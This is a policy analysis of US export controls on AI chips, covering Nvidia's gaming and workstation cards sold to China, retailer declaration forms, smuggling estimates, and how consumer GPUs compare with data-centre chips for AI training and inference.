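The RTX 5090D kept all the cores and the clock speed of the RTX 5090. Nvidia reduced only the speed of its AI arithmetic, by 29%, so most games ran about as fast on both cards. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a limit on AI performance with little effect on gaming performance, at least if it can restrict the AI circuits separately.

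The second version also has a quarter less memory, 24 gigabytes instead of 32. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip designed to fit under the 2023 limits. It imposed the requirement in letters to individual companies, and these letters reportedly set a limit of 1,400 GB/s on memory bandwidth. The original RTX 5090D exceeded that limit and the second version is just below it, which probably explains the change.

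Owners can overclock a chip, running it faster than its advertised speed, which could push a product this close to a limit over it. In June 2026 the card maker Colorful displayed an RTX 5090D v2 with two power connectors for overclocking, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026). If the card's AI speed rose in proportion to its clock speed, a 1.1% increase would take it past the 4,800 limit. CSET bases its ratings on advertised speeds, and a regulator would have little choice but to do the same for cards already in people's homes.

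The cuts are more an extra cost than a barrier for someone building a cluster, who needs 141 RTX 5090Ds to match the peak AI speed of 100 RTX 5090s. The uncut cards also reach China. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who deal in restricted Nvidia products there, and repair shops that salvage parts from broken ones. Chinese law does not prohibit this trade, so the dealers have little reason to hide from local authorities.

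### Six million workstation cards

Nvidia has applied the same method to professional cards. The RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card, has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many cores as the RTX 5090, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than three million of the cards, at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million. One smaller buyer, the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology, announced a purchase of 20,000, according to Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026).

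The companies plan to use the cards mainly to run finished AI models (inference), according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Firms of this size do such work in data centres. But the consumer relief depends on how Nvidia designs and markets a chip, not on how the buyer uses it. The core count suggests that the card uses the same silicon as the RTX 5090, with an area of about 750 square millimetres. A data-centre product with that chip would need at least a notice to BIS at any TPP from 2,400 up to the ceiling.

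Three million cards with a TPP just under 4,800 each would have the same peak speed as about 900,000 H200s, but slower memory and slower links between cards would make them less useful.

Supply has been the tighter constraint. Nvidia told partners in October that they might get 5 to 10% of what they had asked for, and one of Reuters' sources said the company could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported a much lower share. One per cent of $70 billion would buy about 61,000 cards, equal in peak speed to at most 19,000 H200s. Stan reports that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in early 2027. Nvidia is expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for its newest data-centre chips, so the shortage comes from competition for factory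 space, not the export rules.

Renting chips abroad has also become harder. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners, and *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports the company's warning about the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### China's own limits

Chinese officials have restricted these products too. GamersNexus reported that the country's internet regulator had called some American graphics products a security risk and asked about hidden access for the US government. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D, the predecessor of the RTX PRO 5500.

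That card sold poorly, but official pressure was only one possible reason. Stan says Chinese firms were hoping for permission to buy more powerful chips, while Kwon says they found the card too expensive for its performance. Nvidia discontinued it, and its price in China has since doubled. The increase suggests that buyers had rejected the card because they expected something better, and changed their minds when nothing better arrived.

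Reports conflict on whether China is blocking imports of gaming cards. In 2026 Wccftech reported that China was refusing import permits for the RTX 5090D v2. Colorful then told the same site that the authorities had made no such decision and that it was still making and selling the card. Colorful has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but its continued sales make a complete ban unlikely. The News International reported in *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) that by September the industry ministry was asking companies how many of the new workstation cards they planned to buy, and might ease its earlier restrictions.

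### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some licence applications for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below both limits, but the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to include it.

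Besides the 50% cap on shipments to China and the screening of remote users, an applicant must meet several conditions:

- The product was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer has adequate physical security and is not a military or weapons user.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks every shipment there, although it may test a sample.
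- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on AI models trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

Top gaming cards fall within the rule's technical limits. The RTX 5090's TPP is less than a third of the maximum, and its memory bandwidth is just over a quarter of the maximum. The rule is not limited to data-centre chips, and its definition of memory bandwidth expressly includes GDDR, the kind of memory gaming cards use. The RTX 5090 had also been on sale in the United States for a year.

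However, the conditions suit a company that buys thousands of chips for one secure building, not a shop, which cannot describe the physical security of its customers' homes. BIS expects only about 100 additional applications a year. The new policy also applies only to exports from the United States. If a manufacturer ships a card to China directly from a factory elsewhere in Asia, officials still presume that they will refuse the licence. Sending a data-centre chip through an American laboratory may be worth the cost, but a $2,000 gaming card leaves much less money to cover it.

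Whether a faster server chip is now easier to license than a slower gaming card depends on the buyer. A Chinese company that wants 10,000 processors can seek a case-by-case licence for either product, but it can also try the 25-day notice for the RTX 5090, which is not open to the H200, so the slower chip still has the legal advantage. Neither route works for ordinary retail sales, so a Chinese gamer cannot buy an RTX 5090 from an authorised local shop, even though a Chinese technology company may lawfully receive an H200, which has 2.4 times the TPP.

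Under the January rule, officials still presume refusal if a Chinese company wants the chips at a site outside China and Macau. The company could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than in Tokyo, even though Japan is an American ally.

### Ordinary processors cross the line

The 2023 thresholds also cover products that BIS probably did not intend to control. CSET examined more than 900 chips and found that some general-purpose processors, the main chips in servers and PCs, already exceeded the thresholds. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need a notice to BIS before export to China. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence. The D1 is a weak example of unintended control because Tesla designed it to train AI, but the Xeons are ordinary server parts.

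Intel's processors crossed the threshold because Intel added circuits that multiply matrices. CSET calculates a processor's speed by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores at their boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz, it performs 380 trillion operations a second. This gives it a TPP of about 3,040 and a density of about 2, which put it in the band that requires a notice. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, which is outside every band.

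CSET points out that BIS has not said which clock speed to use. A technical note in the regulations calls for the theoretical maximum, which favours the higher speed, but exporters still have to guess, and the choice determines whether the control applies.

CSET does not say whether BIS should exempt these processors. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running AI models and free their specialised chips for developing new models. Without one, Chinese buyers may turn to domestic processors for fear of losing American supplies, which could reduce sales for Intel, which earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. American companies could also disable the matrix circuits in processors sold in China, much as Intel permanently switched off a set of instructions in its 2021 PC processors.

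PC processors are much further from the limits because they benefit from the consumer relief. The AI circuits in a recent AMD laptop chip perform about 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 400. AMD (2026) publishes export ratings for its Ryzen consumer processors using adjusted peak performance, the 2006 measure that leaves out short-number arithmetic. A computer can therefore move towards the TPP limit while staying far below the limit for adjusted peak performance.

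### When mid-range cards and consoles would follow

The ceiling of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022. If it stays there and performance keeps growing at its past rate, the time left for a product is

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(4,800 ÷ current TPP)

Nvidia's model numbers make it possible to compare cards with the same position in its range:

| Position | 2018 card and TPP | 2025 card and TPP | Doubling time | Reaches 4,800 |
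|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-fastest in 2025 | RTX 2080: 1,290 | RTX 5080: 3,602 | 4.3 years | Late 2026 |
| Mid-range | RTX 2070: 955 | RTX 5070: 1,976 | 6.1 years | About 2033 |

New cards come out in generations, so the first result means the RTX 5080's successor would exceed the ceiling if it followed the trend. The mid-range date is less certain. AMD's RX 9070 XT, which cost $599 when it launched in 2025, already has a TPP of about 3,100. A new number format could also raise ratings suddenly, or manufacturers could devote more of each chip to graphics and less to AI.

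A games console could reach the control threshold, a TPP of 4,800, before Nvidia's mid-range cards do. The PlayStation 5 of 2020 performs 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 330. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 Pro of 2024 at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, because it added AI circuits to sharpen images. If that figure does not count gains from skipping zeros, the TPP is 2,400. The sevenfold increase came from a change of design, so projecting it forward would be wrong. But a successor with only twice the Pro's AI speed would reach the threshold. Sony could then sell it in Chinese shops only if it slowed the AI circuits, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090D, or if BIS raised the threshold.

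## Limits set by manufacturers and shops

A government can stop a graphics card from crossing a border, but the manufacturer and the shop that sells the card have more contact with its owner. Nvidia has twice tried to discourage particular uses of its gaming cards, first through a software licence and then through the software itself. In 2026 the American computer chain Micro Center began asking buyers to promise to keep their cards in the country.

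### The data-centre clause

Around New Year 2018, Nvidia added a clause to the software licence for its GeForce and Titan gaming cards. The Register did not find it in a copy dated 31 December 2017. Under the clause, the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the calculations behind cryptocurrencies. It applied to the drivers, the programs that let a computer use a graphics card, rather than to the cards. But a card performs poorly without Nvidia's own drivers, so the company had some control over hardware it had already sold.

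Nvidia had an obvious commercial motive. Its GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while the Tesla V100, a data-centre card, cost over $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which justified a price 13 times as high. But it was only about a quarter faster at 32-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's specifications, so a laboratory that needed only 32-bit precision got roughly ten times as much computing for its money from gaming cards. A technician who supported a medical research facility told The Register that this precision was enough for much of the data there, and objected that the clause exposed researchers to legal threats.

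Nvidia's explanation was that it had never designed gaming cards to run day and night in crowded server racks. The blockchain exception suggests this was not the whole reason, because cryptocurrency miners were running gaming cards in the same conditions. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggested that Nvidia was happy to make short-term sales during what looked like a cryptocurrency bubble, but wanted to sell expensive AI chips in the longer term. Those sales to miners were considerable. In 2022 Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty after the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had failed to tell investors how much mining contributed to its gaming revenue at the time.

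There is little public evidence of what the clause achieved. Nvidia loosely described a data centre as a large installation that gives many users constant access to GPUs, and said it did not intend to stop research below that scale. If it heard of a breach, it would contact the user and try to settle it case by case. The clause probably mattered most to server makers such as Dell and HPE, which depended on Nvidia and could hardly sell GeForce servers against its wishes. It didn't end the use of GeForce cards in data centres, since smaller cloud companies such as RunPod have openly rented out RTX 4090s.

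A licence term does little to stop a buyer who is already prepared to break export law. The term may be more useful to Nvidia when the company claims BIS's exemption for consumer chips, as evidence that it does not design or market gaming cards for data centres, even if customers use them there.

### The mining limiter

By early 2021 Nvidia no longer welcomed miners as buyers of its gaming cards. The price of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was rising, and miners were competing with gamers for scarce cards. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. It also announced a line of mining processors that could not drive a display. In May it extended the limiter to new versions of three faster cards.

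Ethereum mining was relatively easy to detect. Miners competed to find a number that gave an acceptable result when put through a fixed formula. The formula made a graphics card continually fetch small pieces of data, in an unpredictable order, from a table of several gigabytes. Games do not normally use memory this way. Miners could not change the formula, because the network would have rejected their results.

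Nvidia said that checks between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining speed. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, the company accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some of the cards. The limiter on later cards lasted longer, but outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. By then, a group that had broken into Nvidia's network had also demanded that the company remove the limiter.

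Nvidia dropped the limit in a driver released in October 2022. Ethereum had switched in September to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose. It is doubtful that the limit helped gamers. Cards sold for well above their recommended prices throughout 2021, and became cheaper in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices fell. The special mining processors brought in $550 million in the year to January 2022, but only $24 million in the final quarter.

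Proposals to build limits into AI chips need to account for this record. The owner of a card has unlimited time to experiment on it and, in this case, could earn money by removing its limit. Removing a software limit also takes less work per card as the number of cards grows, because a programmer who succeeds once can send the result to everyone, whereas a smuggler has to move every card.

But the limiter was a commercial measure. It only had to make gaming cards unattractive enough for miners to buy something else, not resist a determined government, and at worst its failure cost Nvidia some sales of mining processors. It also had to work in a cheap consumer product without slowing down games. Engineers designing a security feature for data-centre chips could accept higher costs, pay outsiders to attack the design before release and keep tighter control over test software. The episode is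 therefore poor evidence that such a feature must fail, though it is better evidence against relying on a manufacturer's assurance that nobody can remove one.

AI training would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining because developers often change their training methods, and training is mostly matrix multiplication, which games also use to sharpen images. A limiter would have to let some training through or risk slowing down games. Blunter limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on recognising what an owner is doing. Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3 whether or not the owner had a cluster, and Nvidia slowed all AI arithmetic on the RTX 5090D.

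### Micro Center's declaration

At the end of September 2026, a customer at a Micro Center shop in Tustin, California, wanted to buy a PC containing an RTX 5090. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, the manager said the customer would have to fill in a declaration and let staff scan a driving licence. The shop had introduced the procedure two days earlier.

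Buyers give their name, address, contact details and a government photo ID. WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026) reports that every buyer must also state where they will use the hardware and why, while *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions these details only for purchases on behalf of someone else. All buyers promise that the product will stay in the United States.

No federal rule appears to require the form, as TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) also concluded. The form closely resembles the advice in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025). BIS encouraged sellers of controlled chips to consider collecting the customer's name, address and intended use, the installation address and a signed certification, in addition to their existing checks. Micro Center went further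 by asking for photo ID, which the guidance does not mention. BIS lists a home address as a warning sign only if the customer orders more chips than one person would plausibly use, so somebody buying a single gaming PC would not normally arouse suspicion.

Micro Center had not explained its decision by 3 October, but it had a legal reason to be careful. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, but a seller may not go ahead if it knows that the buyer intends an illegal export, and BIS warns companies not to avoid finding out. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, argue that the law encourages companies to do only enough checking to stay out of trouble, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. A signed declaration helps protect the shop by showing that it asked, and makes it harder for a buyer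 who later exports the card to claim ignorance.

The promise in Micro Center's terms is also broader than the law, because it bars the buyer from taking an RTX 5090 to any other country for any reason. BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to China and certain other countries, but an American moving to Britain could normally take the card along without one.

Reports conflict on whether Micro Center records serial numbers. WinFuture and 凤凰网 found no space for one on the declaration form, but HardverFokusz's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the shop's manager said the company could trace hardware by serial number. Both may be right, since a shop can link a serial number to a sale in its own records. If Micro Center does not do this, investigators who found one of its cards in China could not connect it to a declaration. Even if it does, they could find only the first buyer, who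 might not be the exporter. TechSpot asks what would happen if the owner sold the PC years later or a thief took it.

Micro Center's reported purchase limit might do more than the promise. Two people on Reddit said the company had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If it applies that rule consistently, a reseller who wants 1,000 cards from its shops needs 1,000 different customers. The limit would also help ordinary buyers find a card. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* notes that some customers welcomed the declaration as a measure against scalpers, who buy scarce products to resell at a profit. TechSpot reported that a shop in Osaka had already refused in 2025 to sell the RTX 5090 and 5080 for use abroad, apparently to protect local supply. The RTX 5080 is below the American threshold, so export law cannot explain the restriction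 on that card.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The value of checking shop customers depends on how much smuggling starts in shops. In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases.

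Grunewald and Fist's evidence included investigations by six news outlets and their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. The total implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers could have been advertising the same goods. A Chinese start-up founder independently guessed that China had more than 100,000.

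The paper is less cautious in places, describing the evidence as strongly suggesting that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, although its own range starts at 10,000. In October 2023 the same researchers had estimated only a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. The estimate changed so much partly because of new reporting and partly because it depends heavily on a few cases.

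Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. At 1%, smuggling would hardly have affected the export controls, while at 40% it would have undone much of their effect. Better data are hard to get. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, and China restricts investigations on its territory. The researchers want more money for BIS and chips with a way to verify that they are not in China.

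Prosecutions since then make the bottom of the range look less likely. In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles over shipments allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If the other servers cost the same and each held eight chips, a common number, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. This case alone would nearly reach the 10,000 at the bottom of the estimate, though some of the shipments may date from 2023.

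Another alleged scheme was far larger, at $2.5 billion. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* (2026) covers charges against three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. In a smaller case, the Department of Justice described an order worth about $170 million for 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. These are allegations, and an order does not prove that the servers were delivered. By contrast, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in an operation in which authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *‘Operation Gatekeeper’ Disrupts Trafficking Network and Seizes More Than $50 Million*.

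These cases mostly involve companies dealing in expensive hardware rather than people buying one PC, though some reports mention gaming cards. Connor's (2026) report on smuggling, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, linked both cards to the California case, but the RTX 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, after the period that Kovar gives for the shipments. HotHardware's *MSI Denies Involvement In Smuggling Pallets Of GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs* describes a photograph of several pallets of the cards in China, and says that MSI, the manufacturer, denied any role. The pallets suggest a wholesale source, which a form at a shop counter would not affect.

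Grunewald and Fist cite a reported order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. About 5,700 RTX 5090 gaming cards would provide the same total processing performance. TechSpot gives $7,000 as a typical minimum price for the card. At that price, the cards would cost $40 million, a third as much as the H100s, although the H100 price included servers. A buyer could therefore have a financial reason to try gaming cards, but would need 5,700 willing customers to buy them from a chain that sold only one per person.

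## Can gaming cards replace data-centre chips?

Gaming cards can replace data-centre chips for running many finished AI models and for most fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training. They could in principle also be used to train a large model from scratch, but no developer is known to have done this at close to the scale of the leading laboratories.

TPP overstates how well gaming cards perform in training. By that measure, 5,700 RTX 5090s match 2,400 H100s, but matching them in ordinary training would take about 11,300. In such training, a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up thousands of results. Developers usually keep the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed with a 32-bit total, but TPP is based on their full speed. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model cheaply,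 calls this speed limit artificial.

### Speed, memory, links, power and price

| Chip | Training speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Power (W) | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 165 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | 450 | $2,000 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 210 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | 575 | $2,000 at launch, $8,500 in October 2026 |
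| H100 (data centre) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 | $30,000 |
| H200 (data centre) | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | 700 | $30,000 or more |
| B200 (data centre) | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 |

Nvidia does not publish list prices for its data-centre chips. The figures for the H100 and the RTX 4090 come from *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training language models with consumer cards.

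At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered about three times as much training speed per dollar as a $30,000 H200, or 2.7 times according to *Puro-2B*. That advantage disappears if the card costs more than about $6,400. By October 2026, the cheapest custom models in the United States cost $8,500, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarises a Tom's Hardware report. The H200 also delivers nearly four times as much training speed per watt.

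Gaming cards have less memory partly for commercial reasons. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia also makes professional cards with larger amounts of the same type of memory that gaming cards use. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Upgrades RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With Monstrous 72GB VRAM* describes a workstation card with more than twice the RTX 5090's memory, though with a quarter less bandwidth.

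### A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on RTX 4090s

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the cards achieve 30% of their peak speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the job needs

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (165 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 × 86,400) = 2.3 million card-days

The run would need about 23,400 gaming cards for 100 days, or 3,900 H200s for the same time at the same utilisation. The gaming cards would cost $47 million at $2,000 each, against at least $117 million for the H200s. They would draw 10.5 megawatts instead of 2.7, but at eight cents a kilowatt-hour the extra electricity would cost only about $1.5 million. The developer would also need about 2,900 eight-card servers instead of fewer than 500, which would further reduce the saving.

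The speed used in this calculation is sound. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on training an image generator on a single RTX 4090, measured 84.2 trillion FLOP/s at 51% utilisation, which implies a peak of 165 trillion.

The 30% utilisation figure is much less certain. Small experiments have reported higher figures. *Quartet II* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, reports 92% for ordinary 16-bit training on one RTX 5090, and *Puro-2B* reports about 73% on a cluster of them, using a measure adjusted for mixed number formats. But these models had only one or two billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Even if the Asuka-FM card had kept up its measured speed for all 149 hours of training, it would have performed about 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and the run in the example is more than 200,000 times as large. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a better guide to utilisation at scale.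 Meta reported 38 to 43% when training it on up to 16,000 H100s. A developer who got 30% from 23,400 gaming cards would therefore be doing very well, and at 15% they would need twice as many cards.

### Splitting the model

During training, a chip has to store more than the weights. A common method needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. By a common rule of thumb, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training suits a model of about 290 billion parameters. Storing one copy of that model with its gradients and averages would take 4,600 gigabytes, which is the memory of at least 193 RTX 4090s or 33 H200s. The intermediate results of the calculation also take up memory, which is why *Quartet II* could fit a model of only 1.1 billion parameters on an RTX 5090.

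Developers can move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but the card then has to fetch it through a slow slot. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared eight-chip servers on language models, including one with seven billion parameters. The A800, the data-centre chip Nvidia made for China, was more than 50 times as fast as the RTX 4090 in nearly every test, although its peak training speed is less than twice as high. When the researchers stored the numbers in fewer bits, the gaming cards reached half the A800's speed, because most of the gap had come from moving data rather than from arithmetic.

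Splitting the model among cards also makes them wait for data from each other. A language model is a stack of layers. Suppose eight RTX 4090s share each layer of a very large model. For every token and layer, each card does about 2.4 billion operations, which take 15 microseconds at full speed, and sends about 230,000 bytes to the others. Sending the data at 32 GB/s in each direction takes another 7 microseconds, so the cards spend a third of their time waiting, compared with a sixth for H200s.

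If 48 cards share the layer because eight have too little memory, the arithmetic takes 2.4 microseconds per card but the exchange takes 8. The cards are then idle more than three-quarters of the time, even before counting the slower network between servers. Engineers would avoid this by giving different layers to different groups of cards, which need to exchange much less data. But later groups are idle until the first results reach them, and keeping all the cards busy takes careful scheduling.

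Small groups of gaming cards can work well together. *ProTrain* (2024) describes memory-saving software that trained a model with ten billion parameters on four RTX 3090s, 3.5 times as fast as on one. Still, at the reported 2,493 tokens a second, a full training run of 200 billion tokens would take about two and a half years.

Gaming cards also lack some of the software for exchanging data. Nvidia's drivers stop RTX 4090s from reading each other's memory directly, so the data goes through the main processor. *LLMQ* tested several ways of exchanging data between four cards. In one set of tests, the RTX 4090s processed between 4,300 and 7,800 tokens a second, while four L40S server cards, which use the same chip design, stayed between 9,500 and 10,000. The paper also found that the cheap RTX 5060 Ti often made slightly better use of its processor than the RTX 4090, whose processor is three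 times as fast but whose connection to the computer is no faster. A faster gaming processor therefore adds less speed than its specifications suggest unless its connections are faster too.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight of a model takes as much memory per parameter as training it from scratch, so most developers with small budgets freeze the original weights and train a few additional ones. For example, a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million entries. A developer can leave it unchanged and add the product of two smaller tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which have only 262,000 entries between them. Training then requires 16 bytes for each of only 0.4% as many parameters.

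The frozen weights can also be stored in four bits each. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up 15 gigabytes, which leaves nine of an RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes for everything else. Training on ten million tokens, or several dozen books' worth of text, would take about ten hours at 30% utilisation. An H200 would be faster and could hold a larger model, but a buyer who can wait overnight can do this job on the RTX 4090.

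This applies to only some of the training companies do on finished models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, can use enormous amounts of compute. A large model also still needs many linked cards to hold it.

### Running models for users

Gaming cards are most competitive at inference. Each copy of a model can serve its own users, so a company can add servers without linking them tightly. When a chip generates text for one user, its speed is limited mainly by how fast it can read the model's weights from memory. For the 15-gigabyte model, the upper limits are about 67 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, 119 on an RTX 5090 and 320 on an H200, all faster than people read.

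At $8,500, the RTX 5090 has lost its price advantage in training, but it still has about 30% more memory bandwidth per dollar than a $30,000 H200. However, a data-centre chip gains more from serving many people at once. It can read a model weight once and use it for dozens of conversations if it has enough memory to store them all, and the H200's 141 gigabytes help with that.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored in four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least 16 RTX 5090s but only four H200s. The RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory, is a compromise, since six of them could hold the model. It also offers more memory per dollar than an H200, which makes it a reasonable purchase for inference.

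### The IAPS study of consumer cards

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined in 2024 whether China could use consumer cards to get round American controls. For IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the researchers reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing and simulated Chinese stockpiling up to 2035 in three scenarios:

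- In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally but avoid buying so many that the United States tightens the rules. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip manufacturing worked and policy on consumer cards stayed much the same.
- With massive investment, they buy as many as they can and keep broad access to the market. The study treats this as an upper bound, because purchases on that scale would probably provoke a response.
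- With improved enforcement, they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some.

The study found that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or millions of cards within ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Driver software, awkward card sizes and the lack of support and warranties would cause problems, but IAPS thought substantial engineering could solve them.

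Chinese users were probably already relying on these cards for small and moderate jobs. The study estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast for large training runs in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It found that the stockpile would still be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. The GPT-4 finding is plausible, because outside estimates put that model's training at around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which 300,000 RTX 4090s could perform in 16 days at 30% utilisation or in about seven weeks at 10%.

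But according to the study, China was unlikely to keep up with the leading developers this way. The whole stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. Whether anyone would build it depended mainly on how many of those chips China could make, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services.

IAPS's recommendations were fairly cautious. It wanted BIS to replace the legal distinction between consumer and data-centre products eventually, but to keep it for the time being because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It said BIS should monitor where the cards go, require exporters to check their customers properly, and refuse licence exceptions to blacklisted organisations and their close associates, and for future cards well suited to large AI jobs. It wanted Congress to raise BIS's budget from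 $191 million to the $223 million the agency had requested, and to make clear that BIS can restrict consumer cards. Manufacturers, it said, should withdraw warranties and support from cards used in data centres, avoid risky distributors and make the two kinds of product more distinct.

Newer hardware has changed several of the numbers. An RTX 5090 at $8,500 costs more than a quarter as much as an H200, while the earlier figure was less than a tenth. The B200 has more than ten times the RTX 5090's peak training speed, or 5.4 times its TPP, so the best data-centre chips may already have a larger lead than the study forecast for 2035. The study also expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as top consumer cards, but Huawei's Ascend 910C, rated at roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, is nearly four times as fast as the RTX 5090 in training. These changes weaken the case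 for stockpiling gaming cards, and so does smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which have as much peak training speed as about three million RTX 5090s.

However, the study correctly warned that Nvidia might stop limiting how useful its cheaper cards are for AI if they became its only way into the Chinese market. The RTX PRO 5500 fits that warning well, although it is a professional product. Refusing licence exceptions would not stop its sale, because it is designed to stay below the level at which it would need one.

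### RTX 5090s in Chinese servers

Some evidence now suggests that gaming cards are entering AI servers in large numbers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* reported in September 2026 that the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States cost more than $5,000. Hintze, in *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke*, found none below 5,000 euros in Germany, where the card had launched at 2,329 euros, and cited claims that Chinese AI companies were hoarding the cards.

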